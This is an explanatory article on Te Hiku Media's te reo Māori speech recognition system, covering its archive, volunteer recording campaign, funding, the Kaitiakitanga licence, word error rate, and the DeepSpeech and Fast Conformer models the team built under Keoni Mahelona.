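# Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recognition system and Keoni Mahelona's engineering choices

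## The archive, the team and how speech recognition is measured

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in Kaitāia, a town in the far north of New Zealand. It runs a radio station, an online television service and a data science team. The team has built automatic speech recognition (ASR) software that turns spoken te reo Māori (the Māori language) into text. Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian engineer, leads the technical work as chief technology officer.

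The organisation began on 10 December 1990 as an iwi (tribal) radio station, and it still belongs collectively to five iwi of the Far North: Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Its staff used its formal name, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, when they wrote *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), a history of the station and its reasons for building its own technology. The station developed the speech recogniser because it held thousands of hours of spoken Māori and had hardly anyone to transcribe them.

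### The recordings

An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English. Teachers shamed and sometimes beat pupils who spoke Māori, and migration to the cities later broke up the communities that still used it. Within a generation the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90 to 12 percent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Activists began to reverse the decline in the 1970s. Parliament made Māori an official language in 1987, and the government started to fund iwi radio in 1990.

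People who learned Māori at home from their elders speak it with the accent and idioms of their own iwi, and draw on its local history, while textbooks often teach one standard version. The archive includes recordings of Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century and whose grandson, Peter-Lucas Jones, now runs Te Hiku Media. The station's developers want their software to understand speakers like her, and learners to hear them.

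Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori (the Māori Language Commission), in its *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* (2025), gives 213,849 speakers in the 2023 census, the most ever, though use in the home and the proportion of Māori who speak the language are declining. The total is 4.28 percent of New Zealanders, according to RNZ's *Concern over low percentage of Māori speaking te reo* (2024). It does not show how many native speakers remain because, as Lane notes in *First and second language speakers in the revitalisation of te reo Māori* (2024), the census question covers the languages in which a person can hold a conversation, not their first language. Figure.NZ's *People in New Zealand who can speak Te Reo Māori* provides indirect evidence from 2023, when 1.2 percent of people aged 75 and over spoke Māori well or very well, compared with 2.9 percent of those aged 15 to 24. The old recordings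 therefore preserve a kind of speech that a growing number of speakers does not by itself replace.

For years the station's staff took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings, openings of ancestral houses and seminars by respected elders. Cissy Midtgard interviewed native-speaking elders on air for a programme meant mainly to let people hear the Māori spoken in the region. In his slides for a 2022 workshop, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona put the older archive at about 1,600 recordings, including 50 VHS tapes, 600 digital video tapes and hundreds of cassettes. The station had also gathered 3,500 hours of newer audio since November 2014.

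The elders pushed to put this material online. On 30 May 2013 they met at Mahimaru Marae, a tribal meeting place. Jones recalled in Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019) that those present were native speakers over 75. They passed two resolutions, which Harley (2025), in *Teaching the machines to speak*, summarises as nurturing the Māori spoken in the region and using new technology so that it would survive. One reason to go online was that 84 percent of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North, beyond the reach of a local transmitter.

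YouTube or Facebook would have hosted the recordings for free, but Jones and Mahelona refused, mainly because of the terms. As *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* explains, anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it, which may include training a speech model that Google then sells. The platforms can also cut off a live stream that contains copyrighted music, even if the station has a licence to play it. In the 2022 slides, Te Hiku Media advised other communities to start a radio station but added, "don't store your data in 'free' platforms". The refusal applies to storing recordings, and iwi stations still use social media to direct people to their own sites. Te Hiku launched its own platform, Te Whare Kōrero, in 2014.

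In 2016 Jones set out to interview native speakers in their nineties and wanted a transcript beside each interview so that learners could hover over a word to see its meaning. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe such speech, and those who did found the work slow. If, for example, a fluent listener took four hours to transcribe and check one hour of audio, the 3,500 newer hours alone would take 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Mahelona, thinking of voice assistants such as Siri, began to look for a way to transcribe the recordings by computer.

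### Mahelona, the team and the money

Mahelona trained in engineering and physics rather than speech research. He grew up in Anahola on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi, earned a degree in mechanical engineering in Massachusetts and came to New Zealand in 2009 on a Fulbright scholarship connected with computational nanotechnology, according to Ka Wai Ola's *Faces of the Diaspora*. He finished a master's degree in physics in Wellington in 2011. Jones, his partner, became general manager of Te Hiku in 2012. Mahelona helped analyse its poor finances, rebuilt its website and joined in 2014. Waatea News (2019) reported that a government placement scheme for building science skills in Māori organisations supported his post from 2015.

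At first Mahelona was Te Hiku Media's only technical staff member. In the MacDiarmid Institute's *Keoni Mahelona and Te Reo Māori* (2018), he described his job as using new technology "to make our lives easier", so that colleagues could concentrate on the language. He led the team that built the hosting platform and then the speech tools, and he was still chief technology officer when he spoke about Te Hiku's Hawaiian work at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2025.

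The team has stayed small. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), written by Te Hiku staff including Mahelona, lists eleven people on the data science project, nine of them Indigenous. Three or four data scientists and machine learning engineers examine each new speech model with two or three data and language specialists, who contribute their knowledge of Māori and of the recordings. Together they judge whether the model is good enough to release. Te Hiku has also had outside help, mainly from Dragonfly Data Science, a New Zealand company that worked on the first speech tools.

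In 2018 the Ka Hao Fund, a government fund for Māori technology, gave Te Hiku money for Kōrero Māori, the project that gathered recordings from volunteers and produced the first speech recogniser. Mahelona traces the money for the speech research to a claim under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown, over the radio spectrum that 4G phones use. RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019) reported that in October 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku and Dragonfly a far larger grant, 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years, for Papa Reo, a programme to build language tools for Māori and then for related languages. Papa Reo was the only one of the four data science programmes in that round not led by a university.

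The grant averages almost 1.9 million dollars a year, or about 170,000 for each of the eleven people, though it also has to pay for partners and equipment, including the AI server in Kaitāia. The 2022 slides list "$15M in funding" among Te Hiku Media's achievements, which presumably includes the Papa Reo money. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which also funds Papa Reo, granted a further 999,999 dollars over two years from October 2023 to a project on language tools for climate research, with Mahelona as science leader, according to MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika Smart Ideas*. Few tribal radio stations have budgets like this. Large technology companies spend vastly more, but Te Hiku could pay specialists for years, which a volunteer project could not.

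The main grant is close to its end. MBIE's *Data Science platform* lists funding from 2020 to 2027 and no renewal. Neither the ministry nor Te Hiku appears to have announced a replacement. Meanwhile, the government has moved money towards technology with quicker commercial prospects. A press release in Scoop's *Govt Kept Secret Cuts To Science Funding* describes a transfer of $37.5 million from expiring contracts in the fund that supports Papa Reo to a new Institute for Advanced Technology. The institute is backing a national AI research platform with up to $70 million over seven years. Te Hiku leads none of the five concepts on the shortlist in Tech New Zealand's *Five AI Research Concepts Selected for National Platform Funding* (2025).

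### What a recogniser learns from

A speech recogniser learns from labelled speech, which means recordings paired with their correct text. The software cuts each recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy the sound has at each pitch in each slice. A neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, uses these measurements to calculate a probability for each letter or piece of a word. Its output is random at first. For each recording, a training program compares the output with the correct text and adjusts the network's numbers slightly so that the correct text becomes more probable. After many thousands of recordings, the network produces sensible text for speech that was not in its training data.

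Engineers check this on recordings they kept out of training, because a model could score well on its training recordings just by memorising them. They use a validation set to compare versions during development and a test set for the final score.

All of this depends on the transcript paired with each recording. Te Hiku's data and language specialists transcribe the audio, review it and decide whether it is fit to use. They also set conventions, such as writing numbers as digits and keeping the standard spelling of a word that a Far North speaker pronounces differently. The network learns these conventions, along with any mistakes in the transcripts.

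The 3,500 hours of newer audio did not come with such texts. Mahelona called them "semi-labeled" and said the labels give the language, speakers, topics and a description. These labels help people find an interview, but they don't show which letters go with which sounds. An article from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU credits the 3,500 hours, along with newly collected recordings, with making the first speech-to-text systems possible. Without transcripts, though, Te Hiku could not have used the archive to train a recogniser in the ordinary way. It therefore asked volunteers in 2018 to read prepared sentences aloud, which gave it audio with matching text.

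The gap between having recordings and having labelled speech is also why Mahelona objects to the term "low-resource", which researchers use for languages with little data for training software. He prefers "under-resourced". On the 2022 slides, he wrote that it is insulting to call a language community low-resource "when they still have native speakers ...". His term attributes the scarcity to a lack of investment rather than to the language itself, since the speakers and tapes exist but the money, computers and people to write the transcripts are missing.

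The two words suggest different work to an engineer. Someone who takes the shortage of data as given will look for ways around it, such as borrowing from models of bigger languages or scraping text from the internet, while someone who thinks the data could exist will spend the budget on recording and labelling. Te Hiku has done some of both, but its staffing follows Mahelona's view.

Mahelona's distinction fits a language with many living speakers and little investment, such as Māori, but it has limits. Te Hiku's own staff, Mahelona included, still write "low-resource" in their 2024 paper, perhaps because other researchers search for that term. They also describe a shortage of written Māori that funding can't fix, because people first wrote the language down only in the early 1800s and later attempts to stamp it out limited what speakers wrote. The argument is weaker still for smaller languages.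 Makah, an Indigenous language of the Pacific Northwest coast, has about a dozen speakers left, according to the Pulitzer Center. Paying all of them to record would not produce anything like the range of voices that Māori speakers can provide.

### Word error rate

The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the recogniser's transcript with the correct text and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

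WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of the right ones), D the number of deletions (missed words), I the number of insertions (added words) and N the number of words in the correct text. A lower score is better.

The sentence *kei te mamae tōku kēkē i tēnei rā*, "my armpit is sore today", has eight words. If the recogniser transcribes it as *kei te te mamae tōku keke tēnei rā*, it has inserted a second *te*, deleted *i* and substituted *keke* for *kēkē*. Those three errors give a WER of 3/8, or 37.5 percent.

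The substituted word differs only in its macrons, the bars that mark long vowels. Macrons can change the meaning of a word: *keke* is a cake, *kēkē* an armpit and *kekē* means to creak, as Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) notes. In WER, a word without its macron counts as wrong, just as a completely different word would. If a recogniser got every letter of the example right but left out all the macrons, it would get *tōku*, *kēkē*, *tēnei* and *rā* wrong, and its WER would be 50 percent. If the testers removed the macrons from both texts before comparing them, the WER would be 0. How testers treat capitals, punctuation and numbers can also change the score, so two error rates are comparable only if the testers prepared the texts alike and used the same recordings.

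Publicity usually gives an "accuracy" figure, apparently 100 percent minus the WER. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Lee's post on the blog of the chip maker NVIDIA, reports "92% accuracy", which on that reading means a WER of 8 percent. The share of sentences transcribed without error is well below 92 percent. If each word independently had a 92 percent chance of being correct, a ten-word sentence would be free of errors only about 43 percent of the time (0.92^10). Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult passages, so the actual share is probably higher than that. Accuracy in this sense is also not a true percentage, because a recogniser that adds enough words can have a WER above 100 percent, which makes its accuracy negative.

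WER also counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much it changes the meaning. Leoni and colleagues describe one model that confused *ko* with *kua*, two short words that can open a sentence. Each confusion counts as one error, and the result may still be grammatical. The same model sometimes split *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which counts as two errors and is gibberish. A model with a lower WER can still make mistakes like the second, so Te Hiku's language specialists read the transcripts as well as the scores, and they can hold back a model whose WER has improved.

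## Collecting the speech and training the first model with DeepSpeech

Te Hiku wanted a speech recogniser because few people could transcribe its archive, but it needed transcripts to train one. *Development of Automatic Speech Recognition for the Documentation of Cook Islands Māori* (Coto-Solano, Nicholas and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that an expert can spend up to 50 hours transcribing one hour of speech in an Indigenous language. At that pace, 300 hours of training audio would take 15,000 hours to transcribe.

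Jones, Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan, the station's chief operating officer, avoided the problem by asking people to read prepared sentences aloud, so every recording came with its transcript. The Pulitzer Center reported that many learners who could not have transcribed an elder's recorded speech could do this. The team designed the sentences to cover the full range of Māori sounds. Coto-Solano and colleagues similarly asked speakers of Cook Islands Māori, a related language, to read traditional stories, and their transcribers worked much faster with the source text in front of them.

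Training on sentences read aloud has drawbacks. People reading from a screen rarely interrupt each other or trail off, as people in an interview do, so the training data includes little speech that resembles ordinary talk. If a reader skips or mispronounces a word, the recording also no longer matches the prepared sentence used as its transcript, and the network learns from the error.

### The ten-day campaign

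The team began by recording elders, who came to the station to read phrases. Mahelona told Lee that their voices mattered because "that's the sort of content we want to transcribe", but that the approach "didn't scale". The model also needed speech from children, middle-aged people and second-language learners.

In February 2018 the team invited the public to record on the Kōrero Māori website. *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori* (Collins, 2018) reported 400 new users and one hour of recordings since the campaign launched on Facebook the previous Saturday. Mahelona thought the team needed about 200 hours, which would have taken nearly four years at an hour a week.

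In March the team contacted every Māori community group it could find, including performing arts troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. Within ten days it had 310 hours of speech in about 200,000 recordings from roughly 2,500 people, according to the Pulitzer Center. One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases, about 2 percent of the total. Komene credited Te Hiku's promise to look after the recordings while contributors kept ownership.

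The team's own account of the training gives a similar amount of audio, over 300 hours in 193,000 recordings, but only 1,300 speakers. Lee's figure may be higher because it counts the more than 2,500 people who "signed up", some of whom may never have recorded anything. The lower number is the better guide to how many voices were in the training data. Each speaker contributed an average of about 150 recordings, or 14 minutes of speech.

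A prize for the most recordings rewards speed more than care, and some of the speech was poor. According to Mahelona's slides, the collection had grown to 505 hours by 2022, and Te Hiku had reviewed 148 of them. The average recording lasted 6.6 seconds, which implies about 275,000 recordings. The slides class 17 percent as "poor", for reasons such as incorrect pronunciation. If that share comes from the reviewed hours and the rest are similar, about 86 of the 505 hours are poor.

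Coto-Solano and colleagues had doubts about a public campaign for Cook Islands Māori because they wanted to transcribe elders and expected mostly younger people and learners to take part. Te Hiku had the same mismatch between its volunteers and its archive, but chose to gather a lot of speech first and sort it afterwards. In the 2022 slides, Mahelona advised other communities, "You can always label, you can't always collect". Collecting first makes sense for a language whose oldest speakers are dying, though it leaves a lot of checking for later.

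### The collection platform and the licence

Te Hiku wrote its own software, Corpora, to collect the recordings. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, was starting a similar project called Common Voice at about the same time. A team member explained Te Hiku's choice in *Mozilla Voice STT in the Wild!*, a forum thread for users of Mozilla's speech software. The original reason was that this person already knew Django, a free toolkit for building websites. The team later saw that having its own software also let it fetch recordings directly when training a model and keep them under community control. Common Voice released its recordings to the public, and in 2022 anyone could still download them for any purpose.

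Owning the software also let the team choose its labels. The team marks whether a speaker is native or second-language, and whether the pronunciation and intonation are correct. Engineers can use these labels to leave out bad recordings or check whether a model works worse for native speakers. Mahelona recommends that communities invent their own labels, because supposedly universal ones often reflect European languages. Django suited this approach because a programmer can add a field to the database after the recordings have come in. Visitors to the site could also rate the pronunciation in other people's recordings with a thumbs up or down, while experts in Māori did their own checks.

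The Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence sets the terms for using the recordings and the tools built from them. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* explains that Te Hiku acts as guardian rather than owner and decides requests for access according to Māori custom. An outside organisation may use the data if it respects Māori values, stays within the contributors' consent and passes any benefit back to the Māori people. It may not use the data or tools to surveil, discriminate against or persecute people. Kukutai (2024), a co-founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, adds that the licence for Te Hiku's online language service forbids using it to build collections of Māori text or speech. Te Hiku does not publish the data openly because it expects companies with more money and computers would benefit before Māori could. In April 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that no other organisation had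 yet used the licence and that it was uncertain whether it could be enforced. Coto-Solano and colleagues adapted the licence for their own models that year, allowing non-commercial use.

### How DeepSpeech turns sound into text

When Collins wrote about the project in February 2018, the team had not chosen its speech recognition software. By May it was using DeepSpeech, which Mozilla had released the previous November and modelled on research at the Chinese company Baidu. In *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* (2017), Mozilla reported a word error rate of 6.5 percent on clearly read English. Also in May, Te Hiku's technical partner, Dragonfly Data Science, brought in Miles Thompson, a developer who had been chief technology officer of a financial research company (Dragonfly Data Science, *Deep learning language*, 2018). It also brought in Caleb Moses, a Māori statistical analyst who had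 come across the project on social media and volunteered to help (Dragonfly Data Science, *Ngā mihi ki a Caleb*, 2018).

Older recognisers needed a pronunciation dictionary and several components that specialists tuned by hand. Baidu's *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) described a system that replaced most of this with one network that learns from recordings and their text. Te Hiku had that kind of data but no team of speech specialists.

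DeepSpeech measures a new, overlapping slice of sound every hundredth of a second, so a six-second recording gives about 600 slices. The network advances two slices at a time, which halves the work in its slowest layer.

The network has five layers between its input and output. The first three process each slice together with a few of its neighbours, since a single slice is too short to identify a sound. The fourth layer is recurrent, which means that its result for one slice feeds into its calculation for the next:

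h(t) = g(W · x(t) + V · h(t−1) + b)

Here x(t) is the third layer's output for slice t, and h(t−1) is the recurrent layer's output for the previous slice. W, V and b are numbers that training adjusts, and g turns negative results into 0 and caps large ones at 20. The recurrent layer makes one pass forwards through the recording and another backwards, so its output for each slice draws on the sounds before and after it. The fifth layer combines the two passes. Mozilla instead used an LSTM, a recurrent layer with extra controls over how much the network retains from earlier slices.

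For each slice, the network gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a "blank", which stands for no new letter. A slow speaker may spread one letter over many slices, so the software merges repeats and then removes the blanks. If a dash marks a blank, the sequence *k k – ē ē – k – ē* becomes *kēkē*. During training, the software adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text and adjusts the network to raise that total. Nobody has to mark where each word starts in the audio, which would have been a huge job for 193,000 recordings.

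Letter output suits Māori because Māori spelling closely follows the sounds of the language. Missionaries and others wrote it down in the nineteenth century roughly as they heard it, using only 14 letters, and macrons now mark the five long vowels. English spelling is much less regular, and Hannun and colleagues found plausible misspellings such as *bostin* for *Boston* in their network's raw output. A network that correctly identifies the sounds of an unfamiliar Māori word will usually spell it correctly. It can still miss a long vowel, and English names in a Māori sentence don't follow Māori spelling rules.

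The last step is a search for the best complete text. Hannun and colleagues score each candidate text c for a recording x with this formula:

Q(c) = log P(c|x) + α log P_lm(c) + β word_count(c)

P(c|x) is the probability the network assigns to the text c given the audio x. P_lm(c) is the probability from a language model, which doesn't use the audio and estimates how likely the words are to follow one another from counts in a large body of text. The weight α sets the language model's influence. Each extra word multiplies P_lm(c) by another probability below one, so the language model tends to give higher probabilities to texts with fewer words, and β corrects for this. There are too many possible texts to score them all, so the program builds them letter by letter and keeps only the best few thousand at each stage.

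The earlier sentence about a sore armpit shows how the weight works. Suppose the recording is unclear and the network gives *keke* (cake) three times the probability of *kēkē* (armpit). The word before it is *tōku*, a form of "my" used in Māori for parts of the body but not for food, so the language model might give *kēkē* ten times the probability of *keke*. The team set α to 2.0, which squares that ratio to a hundred to one, so the search chooses *kēkē*. The same setting can cause mistakes when a Far North elder uses an expression that is rare in writing, because the language model's score may outweigh a correct result from the network.

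### The 2018 training run

The team had only 10 to 20 megabytes of Māori text for its language model, probably two to four million words. Hannun and colleagues used 220 million phrases for one of their English models. Two student interns had spent the summer of 2017–18 collecting text for the Māori model. One of them describes the work in *Te Reo Māori in New Zealand Parliament* (2018), a page from Te Pūnaha Matatini, the research centre that supported the project. Te Hiku also built a collection from Hansard, the parliamentary record. According to *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022), Te Hiku's software sorted its words into Māori, English, ambiguous and unclear. Some words are ambiguous because they are spelled the same in both languages. Parliamentary speeches are convenient because they already exist in writing, but they're a poor guide to how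 elders talk at home.

Te Hiku's speech collection was also small by commercial standards. Baidu had recorded 5,000 hours of read English from 9,600 people, about sixteen times as much audio.

Training took 18 hours on one rented Amazon machine, a p3.8xlarge. It had four NVIDIA Tesla V100 graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once, with 64 gigabytes of memory between them, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instances with Up to 8 NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPUs (P3)*. Vantage's *p3.8xlarge* lists a standard price from $12.24 an hour. That matches the price at the time, since Rocha (2017), in *p3.16xlarge AWS instance with 8 x Tesla V100 cards*, gave $24.48 for a machine twice the size. The run therefore cost about US$220:

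18 hours × $12.24 = $220.32

Rocha paid 85 percent less by using spare capacity that Amazon can take back at short notice. With the same discount, the run would have cost about $33. The estimate excludes any failed or experimental runs and the programmers' salaries. Prices may also have been higher in the team's region, which it did not name. Even so, the prize for the recording competition cost more than ten times as much as the computing for this run.

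These amounts fit Mahelona's view that "The hard part is getting the data". According to notes from a Te Hiku Media conference talk, he said that this takes cultural knowledge, whereas a clever programmer can sometimes manage with an open-source project such as DeepSpeech. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) likewise describes a shortage of digitised, labelled data as a primary challenge for Indigenous communities. The programming was manageable partly because Baidu and Mozilla had already done much of it, but Te Hiku still needed experienced data scientists to adapt their work.

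### What the first test measured

The team kept back about 27,000 recordings, 13 percent of the audio, to test the model. The overall word error rate was 14.0 percent. The team also reported separate rates for two groups of recordings:

| | Speakers in the training data | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentences in the training data** | not reported | 6.2% |
| **New sentences** | 13.8% | not reported |

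The model made more than twice as many errors on new text from familiar speakers as on familiar text from new speakers. The lack of variety in the sentences was therefore a bigger weakness than the lack of variety in the voices. Many people had read the same prompts, so the network had already learned which letters tended to follow one another in those sentences. The language model's text may have included those sentences too.

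The team gave no separate error rate for new speakers saying new sentences, the combination that mattered most for the archive because it usually describes an elder in an old interview. That rate was probably higher than 14.0 percent. The 14.0 percent figure is an average, and the other two published rates are lower, so if all three come from the same test, some of the remaining recordings must have had a rate above 14.0 percent. New speakers reading new sentences are the likeliest source. If, for example, they accounted for a tenth of the words, new speakers reading familiar sentences for another tenth, and familiar speakers reading new sentences for the rest, the missing rate would be about 23 percent.

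The overall figure was the one reported publicly. The abstract for Te Hiku's talk in the University of Cambridge's *Kōrero Māori* gives a 14 percent error rate, and the Pulitzer Center reported 86 percent accuracy. The abstract also says Te Hiku was using the tool on its native-speaker archive, but the 14 percent comes from volunteers reading prompts and does not measure how well the tool worked on the archive.

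### Putting the model to work

Te Hiku ran the model as an online service so its other software could send audio and get text back. It used older Amazon machines with graphics processors and bid for spare capacity to keep the price down. Running the service day and night cost about US$1,000 a month, so a week cost roughly as much as the original training run. In the forum thread, the team said the error rate was by then about 10 percent, but did not say which recordings it had tested.

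The service supplied draft transcripts to Kaituhi, the team's transcription tool, where people corrected them. The team planned to show the model's confidence in each word so reviewers could go straight to the doubtful ones. The team ran DeepSpeech this way until it moved to NVIDIA's tools.

The team also used the model to check new recordings, which it called "machine review". The team did not describe the procedure, but the software can presumably transcribe a recording and compare the result with the sentence the volunteer was supposed to read. A close match suggests a good recording. This would save a lot of time, since one person would need about nine working weeks to listen once to the 357 hours that Te Hiku had not reviewed by 2022. But a model trained on mispronounced recordings may accept the same mistakes, and it may reject recordings of an elder whose accent is rare in the collection,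 so human reviewers still need to check such cases.

Researchers also used the Māori model to build a recogniser for Cook Islands Māori, which has about 22,000 speakers. They had first trained Kaldi, an older kind of speech recognition software, on 60 minutes of transcribed speech and got a word error rate of 64 percent. With help from Moses and Dragonfly, they then trained DeepSpeech on the same hour of speech, starting from Te Hiku's model. Coto-Solano and colleagues report that the new model got 31 percent of characters wrong. That is probably the source of the "roughly 70% accuracy" in the Pulitzer Center's article, which mentions tens of hours of data rather than one. Accuracy by character is usually much higher than accuracy by word, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Since the two experiments used different measures, they don't show how much the Māori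 model helped. The researchers considered neither result good enough for practical transcription.

The researchers then transcribed nearly four hours of speech from ten people and tried three systems without Te Hiku's model. DeepSpeech had a word error rate of 41 percent, against 18 for Kaldi and 23 for Wav2Vec2, a newer network already trained on recordings in 54 languages. DeepSpeech needed far more recorded speech than most small languages have, and Te Hiku could use it because the campaign had produced 300 hours. When the researchers tested Wav2Vec2 on people whose speech was not in its training data, its word error rate doubled to 46 percent. Te Hiku's model handled new voices much better, at least when they read familiar sentences, and a likely reason is that its training recordings came from 1,300 speakers. Before the competition, Mahelona had told Collins that the project needed people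 of different ages and genders so that the system could recognise anyone's speech.

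## The bilingual model built with NVIDIA's tools

Nearly everyone who speaks Māori also speaks English, and many switch between the two within a conversation or sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Te Hiku's first model, built with DeepSpeech, was trained only on Māori and could not reliably spell the English parts. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni et al., 2024), a paper by Te Hiku staff including Mahelona, explains that the team built a bilingual model to reflect its language community.

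Because the team used a single model for Māori and English, it didn't need another program to find each switch between the languages, as it would have if it had kept separate models. Finding these switches is difficult even in writing. Mahelona worked on the problem with James, Yogarajan and colleagues (2022) in *Language Models for Code-switch Detection*, and their best program detected the switching points with 87 percent accuracy. Team members Stevens and Thompson described the bilingual model in *The Creation of a Bilingual Māori-New Zealand English ASR*, at a 2023 workshop for Indigenous AI researchers.

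Te Hiku moved from DeepSpeech to the Conformer, a Google design that NVIDIA includes in NeMo, its free toolkit for building speech models. Te Hiku has not published a specific reason for the change, or a test of both designs on the same data, but by 2020 newer networks were making far fewer errors in English than recurrent ones like DeepSpeech. Leoni and colleagues report that the word error rate on Te Hiku's own tests fell from 27 to 10 percent over successive versions of the model. The training data grew more than tenfold over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new design.

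### The encoder

The first part of the network, the encoder, turns sound into a series of numerical descriptions. In *Conformer*, Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020) take 80 measurements of the sound every hundredth of a second. The first layers then merge every four of these 10-millisecond slices into one, so each position in the series covers 40 milliseconds. A recording of 6.6 seconds, the average length in Te Hiku's volunteer collection, goes from 660 slices to 165 positions.

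The series then passes through 17 identical blocks in the large version of the model. Each block takes an input x and calculates an output y in four steps:

x₁ = x + ½ FFN(x)

x₂ = x₁ + MHSA(x₁)

x₃ = x₂ + Conv(x₂)

y = Layernorm(x₃ + ½ FFN(x₃))

FFN is a small network that processes each position on its own. MHSA, or multi-headed self-attention, compares each position with every other position in the recording and uses the comparisons to compute a weighted average. Conv is a convolution, which applies the same pattern detector to a short stretch around each position, about 1.3 seconds in the original design. Layernorm rescales the result to keep the numbers in a workable range. Each step adds its result to what came before, so a block refines the description without replacing it.

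Speech recognition needs both the local patterns that convolution picks up, such as a consonant followed by a long vowel, and the wider context that attention can draw from words several seconds away. That wider context may help settle whether an ambiguous sound belongs to a Māori or an English word. When Gulati and colleagues removed features from the design one after another, taking out the convolution raised the word error rate on a hard English test from 4.5 to 4.9 percent.

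Duncan and colleagues write that they chose "the fastformer variant" of NeMo's large Conformer. They almost certainly meant Fast Conformer, which appears in *Models*, NVIDIA's list of speech models in NeMo. The list has no model called "fastformer", and *Fastformer* (2021) describes an unrelated design for processing long texts. The other published details are consistent with Fast Conformer but don't confirm it, because the ordinary large Conformer also has about 120 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and can use the same vocabulary size.

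Fast Conformer merges eight slices instead of four, so each position covers 80 milliseconds and the 6.6-second recording shrinks to about 83 positions. Attention compares every position with every other, so halving the number of positions cuts the comparisons to a quarter, from about 27,000 to 6,900. The design also shortens the convolution and simplifies the first layers. *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the encoder ran 2.8 times as fast as the original and reduced the error rate on the hard English test from 5.19 to 4.99 percent. With that speed, a team with one training machine can run more experiments in the same time.

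### The transducer and the shared vocabulary

The second part of the network, the transducer, writes the text. DeepSpeech's network gave letter probabilities for each slice without taking into account the letters it had already produced, and a separate language model then corrected the result. A transducer includes the earlier text in the calculation itself:

P(k | t, u) = softmax(J(e(t), p(u)))

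Here e(t) is the encoder's description of position t in the audio. A small "prediction network" produces p(u), a summary of the u pieces of text written so far. J, the joint network, combines e(t) and p(u) into a score for each possible next symbol k, which is either a piece of text or a blank, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After a piece of text, the program updates p(u) and stays at the same position in the audio, and after a blank, it moves to the next position.

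If a speaker says *whakarongo mai* ("listen to me"), the program might output several blanks, then *whaka*, more blanks, then *rongo*, and so on until the audio ends. Training adds up the probabilities of every way of interleaving the correct pieces with blanks, much as it did in DeepSpeech. The program works through the audio in order, but it doesn't necessarily transcribe live, because the encoder normally processes the whole clip first.

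The prediction network learns which pieces tend to follow one another, but only from transcripts that have matching audio. Duncan and colleagues mention no separate language model trained on extra text. Adding such a model to the English Conformer lowered its error rate on the hard test only from 4.3 to 3.9 percent, so the team may have lost little accuracy by leaving it out.

The pieces come from byte pair encoding, which starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece. The team stopped at 1,024 pieces shared between Māori and English. A common Māori prefix such as *whaka* may have its own piece, while a rare word needs several. The transducer takes fewer steps when the pieces are longer.

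English and Māori share an alphabet, so they also share pieces in the model's vocabulary. For example, *he* is both an English pronoun and the Māori word for "a" or "some", and the two are pronounced differently. The vocabulary does not mark which language a piece belongs to, so the network has to learn this from the sound and the surrounding words. This lets the network switch languages mid-sentence, but training on one language can also change how it spells the other.

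Like DeepSpeech, the program chooses the final text with beam search, which builds several candidates at once. Duncan and colleagues call their method "adaptive length synchronous decoding", but its established name is alignment-length synchronous decoding (Saon, Tuske and Audhkhasi, 2020). At each step the program extends every candidate by one symbol, either a piece or a blank, and keeps the best few. The candidates can be at different points in the audio. After ten steps, one may have three pieces and seven blanks, while another has one piece and nine blanks. A 6.6-second recording with 20 pieces of text takes about 103 steps, one for each piece and each of the 83 positions. Saon and colleagues tested the method on English telephone conversations and found it 25 percent faster than keeping all candidates at the same point in the audio, with the same accuracy.

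### Training from scratch on 5,000 hours

NVIDIA offers models already trained on large amounts of speech, which developers can continue training on a new language. NVIDIA made its German model this way, by training its English model further on over 2,000 hours of German speech. Te Hiku instead trained its model from scratch, using only its own data.

Duncan and colleagues say they didn't start from an English model because little labelled Māori was available from outside sources. That shortage explains why they used their own recordings, but not why they rejected an English model, which can be a useful starting point even if it contains no Māori. Their other reason explains the choice better. They hold that data sovereignty, a community's right to control data about itself, obliges them to use recordings "collected with proper permissions". They also expected that a bilingual model with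 good data could compete with much larger multilingual ones. Te Hiku has published no comparison with a version that started from an English model, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision reduced accuracy.

The model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest versions of OpenAI's Whisper. NVIDIA's German model, which is about the same size, takes up 426 megabytes.

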